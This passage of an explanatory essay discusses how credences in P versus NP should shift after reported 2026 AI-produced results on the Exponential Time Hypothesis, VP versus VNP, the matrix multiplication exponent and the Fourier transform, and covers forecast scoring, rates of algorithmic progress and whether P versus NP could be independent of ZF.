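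OpenAI published its proof about six hours after Anthropic's, also with a Lean version. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two approaches partly differ. Neither proof had a documented human review by late November, and Anthropic warned in its documentation that no mathematician had checked its proof. Infobae reports that Aaronson nevertheless presumes that results from these companies are correct if they come with a Lean certificate, unless he hears otherwise.

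That is a reasonable policy for a reader, but claims about P versus NP used to deserve a very different one. In July 2021 a purported solution appeared on a respected journal's website because of what MIT Technology Review calls an administrative snafu, and an expert had to warn people about it. Its appearance there was little evidence that it was correct. A formal proof accepted by three independent checkers has far fewer places where an error could remain, chiefly the wording of the theorem.

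### What the failure of ETH does to a credence in P = NP

Suppose someone had a credence of 0.03 in P = NP and 0.15 in the failure of ETH before October. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would also be subexponential, so P = NP implies that ETH is false. All of the 0.03 therefore lies inside the 0.15. If this person learns only that ETH is false, the rest of their credence disappears and

P(P = NP | ETH is false) = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.20.

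The third number follows from the first two, so someone who held the first two and rejects the third has changed their mind about one of them. If some doubt about the disproof remains, the update is slightly smaller. A person who is 95 per cent sure of the disproof gives P = NP a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, because in the other 5 per cent ETH is true and P = NP is impossible.

Williams's published estimates were 20 per cent for P = NP and 30 per cent for the failure of ETH. By the same rule, learning that ETH is false should raise his credence in P = NP to 0.20/0.30, or 67 per cent. It seems unlikely that he or anyone else would accept this. To show what the rule assumes, the table adds the steps between ETH and P = NP, which Brunner and colleagues list as fallback positions. Each statement in the table implies the one above it. The credences in the first column are invented, apart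 from the 0.15 and 0.03 we started with.

| Statement | Before | If one learns only that ETH is false |
|---|---|---|
| ETH is false | 0.15 | 1 |
| 3-SAT takes at most 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for some ε > 0 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| The exponent can be as small a power of n as one likes | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| The exponent can be a fixed power of log n | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| P = NP | 0.03 | 0.20 |

In October people learned more than the first row. They learned that ETH fails because of algorithms which barely beat exponential time and do not reach the second row. If P = NP, the first algorithm to break ETH could have been of this kind, but it could also have been much faster. Suppose the chance of such a narrow refutation, given that ETH would fall, was 0.3 if P = NP and 0.8 if P ≠ NP. The credence in P = NP is then

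(0.03 × 0.3) / (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

This helps to explain why Aaronson raised his probability that P = NP only from 3 to 5 per cent. If he had learned only that ETH was false, those numbers would imply that he had previously given it a 60 per cent chance of being false (0.03/0.05). He cannot have thought that, because he had argued in public that 3-SAT probably takes exponential time. He must have taken into account how narrowly the algorithms succeed, or revised his prior beliefs.

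A person may honestly do the second. They guessed 0.15 without working out what it implied, and on seeing that it leads to 0.20, they may decide that the guess was too low. This is legitimate for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, but it's also an easy way to avoid ever changing one's mind. Writing down the conditional credence in advance, along with the other two, would prevent that.

### What VP ≠ VNP does to it

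The November proofs favour P ≠ NP, but logic alone does not determine by how much, because VP ≠ VNP is compatible with both P = NP and P ≠ NP. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely VP ≠ VNP was under each.

VP ≠ VNP was very likely if P ≠ NP. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP = VNP over the complex numbers and a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, then small circuits can solve every problem in NP. Most people who believe that P ≠ NP also believe that no such circuits exist, so they were already committed to VP ≠ VNP. For simplicity, we can set the probability of VP ≠ VNP given P ≠ NP to 1.

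The probability if P = NP is harder to judge. Let it be t, and start from the credence of 0.20. After the proofs, the credence in P = NP becomes

0.20 · t / (0.20 · t + 0.80).

This is 0.11 if t = 0.5 and 0.18 if t = 0.9. If t = 1, nothing changes. There is a good argument that t is high. P = NP would make it easy to find out whether a solution exists, but the permanent is the number of solutions. For a table of 0s and 1s showing which workers can do which jobs, it is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do. Counting solutions might stay hard even if finding one became easy, in which case VP ≠ VNP would not be surprising if P = NP.

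The calculation also assumes that, given the answer to P versus NP, the failure of ETH does not change the probability of VP ≠ VNP. This is doubtful because the October algorithms also count solutions. So the November result can reasonably undo part of October's increase, but only someone with a low t would let it undo most of it. Nearly everyone expected the theorem, so it could not have changed people's estimates much.

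Its effect on when they expect an answer can be much larger. In the example of the 3 a.m. visitors, someone thought a proof of P ≠ NP had a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a given year. Before November, the visit would have left them undecided. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raise that yearly chance to 5 per cent, the same visit would leave them with odds of 0.97 × 0.05 to 0.03 × 0.03, or about 54 to 1 in favour of P ≠ NP.

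The lack of a proof that P ≠ NP would also become stronger evidence for P = NP if AI systems worked on the problem for years and proved many other lower bounds but not this one.

### What Aaronson and Williams say now

After the November proofs, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, as Root.cz reports. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* had already raised the question of whether AI would soon produce one. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the new results may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP but will probably not be enough without new approaches, according to РБК-Україна. People also have to absorb the proofs first, and *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* suggests that this could take years.

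There is little evidence of Williams's current view. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a blog post Twyman wrote after the ETH announcement, includes a summary that Claude wrote for him. According to the summary, Williams said that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought P ≠ NP more likely. The summary gives no quotation or number for either statement. One would expect Williams to shift toward P = NP, since his own credences imply a larger increase than Aaronson's do, but the statement attributed to him predates the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

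### Scoring the forecasters

Williams said he felt vindicated, but in 2019 he had given ETH a 70 per cent chance of being true. Squared error measures how far off his forecast was, with lower scores being better. If ETH is false, he scores 0.70² = 0.49, compared with 0.98 for someone at 99 per cent and 0.25 for someone at 50 per cent. He would do far better on the strong form, with 0.25² = 0.06, because he gave it only a 25 per cent chance.

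High confidence can still pay off over many questions. Compare someone who always says 99 per cent with someone who always says 80.

| Outcome | Error at 99% | Error at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is false | 0.9801 | 0.64 |
| The hypothesis is true | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

A failed hypothesis adds 0.3401 more to the confident forecaster's penalty than to the other's, and a true one adds 0.0399 less. After one failure, the confident forecaster needs nine successes to get ahead. The penalties total 0.981 against 0.96 after eight successes, and 0.981 against 1.00 after nine. In the long run, a forecaster who says 99 per cent does better than one who says 80 if more than 89.5 per cent of the hypotheses are true, which is halfway between the two credences.

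The figure of nine depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the confident forecaster needs 15 correct calls. Someone who says 100 per cent and is wrong once gets an infinite penalty under that rule and can never recover, but the penalty under squared error is only 1.

A forecaster who gave the usual expectation a probability of 99 per cent on all ten questions in the table would score 4.90, where lower is better. Giving it 80 per cent each time would score 3.40, and 50 per cent would score 2.50. But the table is biased towards refuted conjectures, so these totals do not show that 50 per cent is the right credence for an open question.

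Adding up scores can also mislead because related questions are not independent trials. If the October algorithms are correct, ETH is false, and so are its strong form, its counterpart for counting solutions, and the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis. Someone who had given all four 99 per cent would lose 3.92 points and would seem to need 35 correct calls to catch up with a forecaster at 80 per cent, even though all four errors came from the single mistaken belief that nobody could speed up this kind of counting.

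Correct predictions can also be counted more than once. If someone proved the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a forecaster who had predicted nine separate hardness results that follow from it would be credited with nine correct predictions and would seem to have made up for the loss on ETH, despite having been right about only one thing. Before comparing records, one should group the questions that a single theorem would settle and count each group once. That leaves only a handful of groups, far too few to show whether complexity theorists who are 99 per cent confident are right 99 times in 100.

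## If a faster algorithm exists, how much faster will it be?

Someone who predicted that 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm may turn out to be right, but the claimed algorithms would save no time on any formula small enough to write down. Most users want to know how much time a new algorithm would save on their own inputs. That amount is unknown, so credence must be spread over many possible values.

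### Growth rate, constant factor and input size

Suppose an old method takes C · nᵃ steps and a new one takes D · nᵇ, with b smaller than a. The speed-up on an input of size n is

S(n) = (C/D) · n^(a−b).

The new method wins only above the break-even size

n* = (D/C)^(1/(a−b)).

Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices shows where the constant factors come from. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Strassen found formulas that need 7 multiplications and 18 additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the formulas also work on large matrices cut into four blocks each. Multiplying large blocks takes far longer than adding them, so saving one multiplication saves time overall despite the 14 extra additions. For n × n matrices, one such cut changes the total from 2n³ − n² operations to (7/4)n³ + (11/4)n², which is fewer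 when n is greater than 15. On real computers the break-even size is usually in the hundreds or thousands, because moving data also takes time.

Cutting the blocks again and again brings the number of operations down to about n^2.807, since 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. Compare this with a hypothetical method that takes 10⁶ · n^2.25 operations. The new method wins only above n = 10^(6/0.557), or about 6 × 10¹⁰. One matrix of that size would fill almost 30 billion terabytes. The break-even size depends heavily on the constant:

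| Constant factor of the n^2.25 method | Break-even n |
|---|---|
| 10² | 3,900 |
| 10³ | 240,000 |
| 10⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 3 × 10²¹ |

Both growth rates are known exactly in this example, so all the uncertainty about the speed-up comes from the constant. Suppose a user with n = 10⁶ thinks the constant has a 10 per cent chance of being 10³ and a 90 per cent chance of being a million or more. The user then has a 10 per cent chance of a 2.2-fold speed-up. Otherwise the new method is slower and the user can keep the old one, for a speed-up of 1. The expected speed-up is therefore about 1.12.

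### From 3 to 2.371 in 55 years

The matrix multiplication exponent ω is the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations. Any formula that multiplies v × v matrices with r products gives an upper bound of log r / log v on ω, because it can be applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix. In 2025, as Kasanmascheff notes, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a formula for 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 products, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's formula require. This gives an exponent of 2.792. Formulas for much larger matrices had already brought the record far below that.

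| Year | Upper bound on ω | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Seven products instead of eight |
| 1979 | 2.780 | Formulas with an error that can be made as small as one likes |
| 1981 | 2.522, then 2.496 | Computing several separate matrix products together |
| 1986 | 2.479 | The "laser method", which extracts matrix products from other formulas |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | A better formula to start the laser method from |
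| 2024 | 2.371339 | Refinements of the 1990 approach |
| Early 2026 | 2.371177 | Further refinements |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | Formulas for multiplying polynomials |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | The same, with a better analysis |

The refinements after 1990 had no practical effect. Lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 saves 0.2 per cent at n = 10⁶ if the constant factor stays the same. If the constant doubled, the newer method would be faster only above n = 10¹⁸⁵⁸. Quanta Magazine (2022) said the record-holding methods of the time were of purely theoretical interest.

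Researchers partly understood why progress had stalled. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists a 2015 theorem by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall. The theorem shows that the usual analysis of the 1990 formula cannot bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that even broad generalisations of it cannot go below about 2.3078. These limits apply to one approach, and the only known lower bound on the exponent for all algorithms was 2. The catalogue gave ω = 2 as the working conjecture.

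### Three polynomial products for the price of one

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) dates OpenAI's first new bound to 24 September and the bound of 9/4 to 2 October. Both proofs start from polynomials, which take much less computation to multiply than matrices. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 products by the school method. But the answer has only 19 coefficients, so one can evaluate both polynomials at 19 points, multiply the two values at each point, and recover the answer by interpolation. This takes 19 products, plus additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which do not affect the exponent here.

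OpenAI found a way to fit three polynomial products into one. If f, g and h are polynomials with ten coefficients each, g and h can both be placed in a longer polynomial with room for 39. The coefficients of g go at the low end and those of h at the high end, with the 19 places between them left empty. Multiplying this longer polynomial by f gives a result with 48 places. The product f · g fills the first 19 and f · h fills the last 19, leaving ten empty places between them.

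We can multiply a third polynomial k, which has 19 coefficients, by a tiny number ε and write it into the empty places of the long polynomial. Ten coefficients of f · k, each multiplied by ε, then appear exactly in the gap, where we can read them off and divide by ε. The rest of f · k adds an error to the other two products, but that error vanishes as ε shrinks. The long multiplication takes 48 products, compared with 57 for the three separate tasks at 19 each. A technique from 1980 then removes ε without changing the exponent.

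These savings help with matrices because the simplest polynomial product, a single number times a list of b numbers, is also a simple matrix product. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. They define P(a, b) to measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from the product of polynomials with a and b coefficients. The base case is P(1, b) = b. The three-for-one construction gives P(a, 4a − 1) ≥ 3 · P(a, a), and a second construction shows that each extra coefficient adds no more to P than the one before it.

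Lengthening the second polynomial from a to about 4a coefficients therefore adds at least 2 · P(a, a), an average of at least 2 · P(a, a)/(3a) per coefficient. Because the gains diminish, the first extra coefficient adds at least the average. By symmetry, the same holds for the first polynomial. Lengthening both by 1 per cent must then raise P(a, a) by at least about 4/3 per cent, so P(a, a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). But multiplying the two polynomials takes only 2a − 1 products, which limits P(a, a) to (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4.

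Much of the improvement comes from a rule for adding up the contributions of several products that share a factor. Doğan and colleagues apply their version of this rule to a formula that Strassen published in 1987 and get ω < 2.3212 in a few lines, which is better than every bound from the laser method. The rule was the only part of this argument that had been missing for almost forty years.

OpenAI's theorem counts each exact operation on complex numbers as one step, and its proof does not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one for matrices of whole numbers. The algorithm obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications. Its exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 2.367 with c = 10 and to 2.261 with c = 100. This limit approaches 2.25 as c grows without bound. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants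 are enormous.

### A claimed floor at the same exponent

An upper bound doesn't rule out a better method. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in October that no combination of the constructions in the new proof, under the rules they allow, gives an exponent below 9/4. This result alone was weak evidence about the true exponent, because the barrier at 2.3078 had also seemed to be a lower limit until someone tried a different approach.

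On 24 November OpenAI claimed that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Its proof links matrices to the task of checking whether a list contains any repeats, which can be done by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Kasanmascheff explains that, according to the proof, an exponent below 9/4 would give formulas for compressing many such sorting networks, each with its own list, into a single smaller network. Repeating the compression would make the network so small that it would violate a separate lower bound for list checking.

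That separate lower bound may be the more important discovery. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives it as n(log n)ᵃ logic gates for some a > 0. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers, including Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed the result in the matrix paper. Williams said the topic had been essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s. A preprint of 4 December, which has not passed peer review, states the bound separately. The matrix theorem thus relies on a step that researchers had failed to prove for about fifty years, which is a reason to check it with particular care.

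The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits that treat the matrix entries as variables and must produce every entry of the product exactly. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* says such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 1,000 this is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method and 260 million for Strassen's. Below n = 16 the formula gives less than n², the number of entries in the product. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, the theorem also applies to formulas that become exact only in the limit, like those with ε. It does not cover programs that manipulate the individual digits of the entries.

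OpenAI wrote a Lean version of the theorem about the exponent. Kasanmascheff says it covers circuits with division, while the Russian report says it covers only circuits without division. The disagreement matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from calculations like this without adding many operations. In an audit organised by Carlos Toledo with help from AI, three proof checkers accepted the version without division. OpenAI has not formalised the bound of n^2.25/2 for every size.

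As of 26 November, the news site The File had searched for published assessments of the lower bound by outside mathematicians and found none. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) labels the bound for fixed sizes an assumption where one of its results depends on it. The upper bound has had much more scrutiny. Doğan and colleagues list seven other papers that simplify or extend it, including two with explicit algorithms, and provide their own Lean version.

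Zhi-Wei Sun made the rival claim that ω = 2 in a September preprint. Sun writes the matrix product as a limit of simpler formulas, then uses interpolation to make the result exact. If he is right, then for some size v there is a formula that multiplies v × v matrices with fewer than v^2.25 products. Anyone could check such a formula by expanding it, provided it was small enough to write out. Kasanmascheff reports machine checks of OpenAI's bound but none of Sun's construction. At the start of December, the bound of 2.25 therefore deserved far more credence than Sun's claim, even allowing for the usual doubt about whether a formal theorem is worded correctly.

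### What the old curve would have predicted

The exponent's distance from 2 fell from 0.807 to 0.376 in the 21 years to 1990, and then progress almost stopped. A forecaster in 1990 could have predicted that the distance would keep halving every 19 years, so that the exponent would pass 2.25 in about 2001 and reach 2.10 by 2026. If the November theorem is correct, no method can ever reach 2.10.

A forecaster in 2024 who relied on more recent data would have made the opposite mistake. The exponent had fallen by only 0.0041 in the 34 years since 1990. At that rate it would have taken about a thousand years to reach 2.25, but it got there in two years.

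Almost all of the exponent's decline came from a few new ideas, but both forecasters treated the decline as steady. Between 1969 and 2024, three advances lowered the exponent by more than 0.05 each, or about one every 18 years. At that rate, the chance of another advance that large within two years is about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks the field changed after 1990 could count only the 34 years since then, which had no such advance, and get about 5 per cent by Laplace's rule of adding one success and one failure. Both figures are rough, but they're much better than the near-zero chance that a smooth curve implies.

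A forecaster would also have had to guess how much the next idea would lower the exponent. The barrier theorems showed that the slow refinements could not continue much further and that a large improvement would need a new approach, but they did not show how far a new approach would go. The common belief that the exponent is 2 rested partly on taste. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." A forecaster who spread probability over the whole range from 2 to 2.37 would have given 2.25 a reasonable chance.

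The lower bound would have been even harder to predict than the upper bound. In October, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* still called a bound of this general kind, one that grows faster than the input for an explicit low-degree polynomial, "out of reach".

### A Fourier transform with a smaller logarithm

The discrete Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies. Applying the definition directly takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps. For n = 2²⁰, or about a million samples, it reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million.

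Root.cz reports that on 24 November OpenAI also claimed an algorithm that takes about n√(log n) steps, where the exponent of the logarithm can be made as close to ½ as one likes. For n = 2²⁰, the base-2 logarithm is 20, so the algorithm would be at most √20, or about 4.5, times faster than one that takes n log n steps, ignoring constant factors.

If the new method's constant factor is C times the old one's, the break-even size is 2^(C²) samples, which is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) for C = 5 and 2¹⁰⁰ for C = 10. Root.cz suggests that the result could affect mobile communications, medical imaging and radar. But a device that transforms 1,024 samples at a time could gain at most a factor of 3.2, and only if the new method's steps were as fast as the old one's.

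OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of a constant times n√(log n) for circuits in which each gate computes a weighted sum of two earlier values. According to Kasanmascheff, the proof splits a hypothetical smaller circuit into its short and long paths. The short paths connect each output to few inputs, and the long paths add only a correction that depends on a few independent combinations of the inputs. The weights of the Fourier transform cannot be split into two such parts. The new algorithm shares work between outputs, predicts many values with little computation and then corrects the errors. OpenAI formalised both bounds in Lean. It is still unknown whether any circuit reaches n√(log n) up to a constant factor.

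Two months earlier, progress on the same problem had looked tiny. On 25 September OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−δ) steps for a small δ, and volunteers competed to increase δ. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, proved δ = 0.0030201659 in Lean, 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ more than the previous certified value. Their model, which differs somewhat from the November one, counts exact operations on complex numbers of any size and also counts data lookups. At n = 2²⁰ their δ saves less than 1 per cent, ignoring constant factors, and their proof repeats a construction 11,640 times, which also affects those factors. These small gains did not suggest that δ would jump to about 0.5.

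### How much do algorithms usually improve?

Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform are famous problems, but not typical ones. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing the successive algorithms for one problem. They used the algorithms' worst-case growth rates to calculate how much faster each family had become at several input sizes, then compared this with the improvement in computer hardware.

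| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Most of the gains come from lower growth rates, so they are larger for larger inputs. Going from n² to n log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 at n = 1,000 and about 33 million at n = 10⁹. About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. These figures largely leave out constant factors, so a method that is faster only on impractically large inputs can still count as progress.

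Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined performance on actual tasks, which includes the effect of constant factors. The domains were satisfiability solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. In competitions, satisfiability solvers became about 5 to 15 per cent faster a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which is optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, had roughly doubled in speed every year. But that example had drawn attention because it had improved so much, and Grace also found faster progress on satisfiability problems that researchers had chosen in retrospect.

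For AI training, algorithmic progress can be measured by how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, that interval implies an improvement of between about 400-fold and 17 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) places many tests on one scale and finds somewhat faster gains, which it describes as broadly consistent with earlier work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such gains apply to models of every size. In its small experiments, the innovations tested explained less than a factor of 10 of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.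 It attributes most of the gain it can explain to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. A small model may therefore have gained far less than 22,000-fold, just as a lower exponent does little to speed up the multiplication of small matrices.

A company deciding whether to wait for next year's scheduling software should look at Grace's kind of evidence, ideally from competitions that fixed their test problems in advance. Sherry and Thompson's record is more relevant to whether the best published growth rate for a textbook problem will improve. Neither helps much in predicting how far ω would fall after a new idea, because the typical algorithm family in the record went long periods without improvement, and the rare jumps don't show up in averages.

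If 99 problems out of 100 get a twofold speed-up and one gets a millionfold speed-up, the median speed-up is 2 but the average is about 10,000, almost all of it from the one problem. Such rare cases are easy to miss. Even if 2.6 per cent of all problem families had a millionfold speed-up, a sample of 113 families would have a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. A forecaster can therefore estimate the typical gain well and still be badly wrong about the average. More data on typical problems hardly help, since they don't show how large the rare gains are.

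For 3-SAT, a better comparison is with problems whose first polynomial-time algorithm was found only after a long search. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first one for linear programming, but in practice it was slower than the simplex method that engineers already used. The first version of the Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena primality test had a proven running time of about the 12th power of the number of digits. Other mathematicians later reduced this to about the 6th power, and programmers kept using the faster tests they already had. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that if P = NP, the first proof might come with an algorithm too slow to use, and that its exponent might fall considerably in the following years.

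## What if the question cannot be settled by proof?

There may be no proof that settles P versus NP. A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms prove neither the sentence nor its negation. *Independence Day* (2013), a post on Lipton's blog, discusses the sentence "if x² = 2y², then x and y are both 0". The sentence is true of the fractions, because no fraction squares to 2, but false of the real numbers, where x = √2 and y = 1 is a counterexample. Both kinds of number obey the usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing, so those rules alone can neither prove nor refute the sentence.

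For P = NP, the axioms are usually those of Peano arithmetic or ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory), a much stronger system that is enough for nearly all of mathematics.

### Would P = NP still be true or false?

The sentence about x and y is true of the fractions whether or not a given list of rules proves it. Most mathematicians would say something similar about P = NP. Programs and formulas are finite strings, which we can number, so P = NP is a statement about whole numbers. Aaronson argues in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that either some program decides 3-SAT in polynomial time or none does, and that independence would mean only that we cannot prove which from the usual axioms.

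Suppose P = NP is true but independent of the axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the axioms also hold in another number system where P ≠ NP. That system contains extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A program that is right about every ordinary formula makes its first mistake there on a "formula" whose length is one of these extra numbers.

In a 2003 survey, *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, Aaronson imagines a game against an all-knowing wizard. We propose a polynomial-time program for 3-SAT, the wizard replies with a formula it gets wrong, we propose another program, and so on. The game continues forever exactly when P ≠ NP. Aaronson suggests that we should expect a question to have a definite answer if and only if we can phrase it in terms of a physical process we can imagine. P versus NP passes this test. The continuum hypothesis, which ZF cannot settle,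 says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It fails the test because no imaginable process runs through all sets of real numbers.

A participant in the forum discussion *What independence between ZFC and P vs NP would imply* takes the opposite view, that P = NP is not a question about reality. The participant argues that even a list of a program's running times at every input length that could physically occur, and far beyond, would not show whether the program is polynomial. Aaronson raises a similar worry about his own game. Physics seems to limit any observer to about 10¹²² bits, and the wizard might run out of replies only after the players had exchanged strings longer than that. He calls this a matter of taste and is willing to accept much larger numbers.

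The dissenters are right that no observation could decide whether P = NP. But independence is a poor reason to deny that P = NP is true or false, because independence means that no proof of any length settles the question, which is itself a claim about infinitely many things. Someone could hold that "for all" claims are true or false but that claims combining "there is" with "for all", such as P = NP, are neither. They would need a separate argument for that distinction.

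### A fast program that nobody can prove fast

If P = NP is true but unprovable, some program solves 3-SAT in polynomial time and no proof shows that it does. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1976), in *Independence results in computer science*, gave explicit programs whose running time ZF cannot settle. A simple program of this kind does the following on an input of length n:

1. It spends n steps listing proofs from the axioms of ZF and looking for a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1.
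2. If it finds none, it prints "done" and stops.
3. If it finds one, it counts to 2ⁿ before it prints "done".

If ZF is consistent, the program always takes about n steps. If ZF is inconsistent, the program takes more than 2ⁿ steps on every sufficiently long input, and ZF can prove this conditional. A proof in ZF that the program runs in polynomial time would therefore yield a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. ZF cannot prove that the program is slow either, unless it proves a falsehood. Tests would not settle the question, because if the search reached its first contradiction after 10³⁰ steps, the program would still be fast on every input that anyone could give it.

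The task is trivial, since a program that prints "done" immediately does the same job and is provably fast. A similar replacement removes part of the difficulty for 3-SAT. Suppose M solves 3-SAT within nᵏ + k steps, but ZF cannot prove this. We can add a clock that stops M after nᵏ + k steps and answers "no" if M has not finished. The clock never changes an answer, and ZF can now prove that the program meets the time limit. Only the correctness of its answers can remain unprovable.

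People could still use such a program to find a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time, and then check the assignment themselves. They would have to take its "no" answers on trust.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft also applied the idea to P versus NP with an oracle. As Aaronson explains, the program that computes the oracle's answers searches for ZF proofs about whether P and NP are equal relative to that same oracle. If it finds a proof that they are equal, it switches to answers that make them different, and vice versa. Either proof would lead to a contradiction, so if ZF is consistent, it cannot settle the question. The oracle therefore never switches and answers "no" to everything. Such an oracle doesn't help any computation, so P = NP with the oracle is true exactly when ordinary P = NP is. But ZF cannot prove that the oracle always answers "no", so the result leaves open whether ZF can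 settle the ordinary version.

### How likely is independence?

Aaronson's 2003 survey did not estimate how likely independence is. In his 2017 survey Aaronson calls it unlikely, a "free-floating speculation" with little or no support from past mathematics. He sorts the known independence results into five classes:

- statements about formal systems themselves, such as their consistency;
- statements about infinite sets in general, such as the continuum hypothesis;
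- statements about measure, metric spaces and complicated sets of real numbers;
- statements that a weak system cannot prove but ordinary mathematics can;
- unusual combinatorial statements constructed by the logician Harvey Friedman.

A proof that P versus NP is independent of ZF would fit none of these classes. The method used to show that ZF cannot prove the continuum hypothesis will not work here, because it does not affect which statements about whole numbers are provable.

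Researchers have shown that some very weak systems cannot prove certain lower bounds. A 1980 result concerns a theory about finite strings that cannot prove that strings of length 2ⁿ exist for every n. If an algorithm for satisfiability needs exponential time, a written record of its run is an exponentially long string. The theory therefore cannot prove that satisfiability needs exponential time, though as of 2003 no one had ruled out that it could prove a bound of n^(log n).

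We can infer little about stronger axioms from such results. Aaronson points out that one of the systems in this research cannot even express the simple counting argument that most functions need large circuits. Friedman wrote in *Aaronson's Summary of Incompleteness* (2017) that nobody knew how to show that P = NP is independent even of elementary function arithmetic, which includes exponentiation but is much weaker than Peano arithmetic. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (October 2026) still describes weak fragments of Peano arithmetic as the natural systems to study. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes the barriers to proving P ≠ NP as giving only "a kind of limited independence" that is more social than formal.

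Aaronson's appeal to past experience is weaker than it looks. Nobody has a method that could show an ordinary statement about whole numbers to be independent of ZF, so one that was independent would look like any other unsolved problem. The claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 are better evidence for his view. If they are correct, a closely related question went unanswered for 47 years because it was difficult, not because it was independent.

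### What an independence proof would imply

Peano arithmetic leaves some natural statements unproved. For example, take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then write the result with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this reaches 0 in five steps. Starting from 4, the next numbers are 26, 41 and 60, and the sequence reaches 0 only after more than 10^(120,000,000) steps. Reuben Goodstein used methods beyond Peano arithmetic to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because the number of steps grows faster than any function that it can prove has a value for every input.

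P ≠ NP has the same logical form as Goodstein's theorem. P ≠ NP means that for every program with a polynomial time limit, there is a formula that the program gets wrong. If we number these programs, we can define R(i) as the formula length up to which we have to search to find a mistake by each of the first i programs. In 1991 Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi related how fast R grows to whether P ≠ NP is provable.

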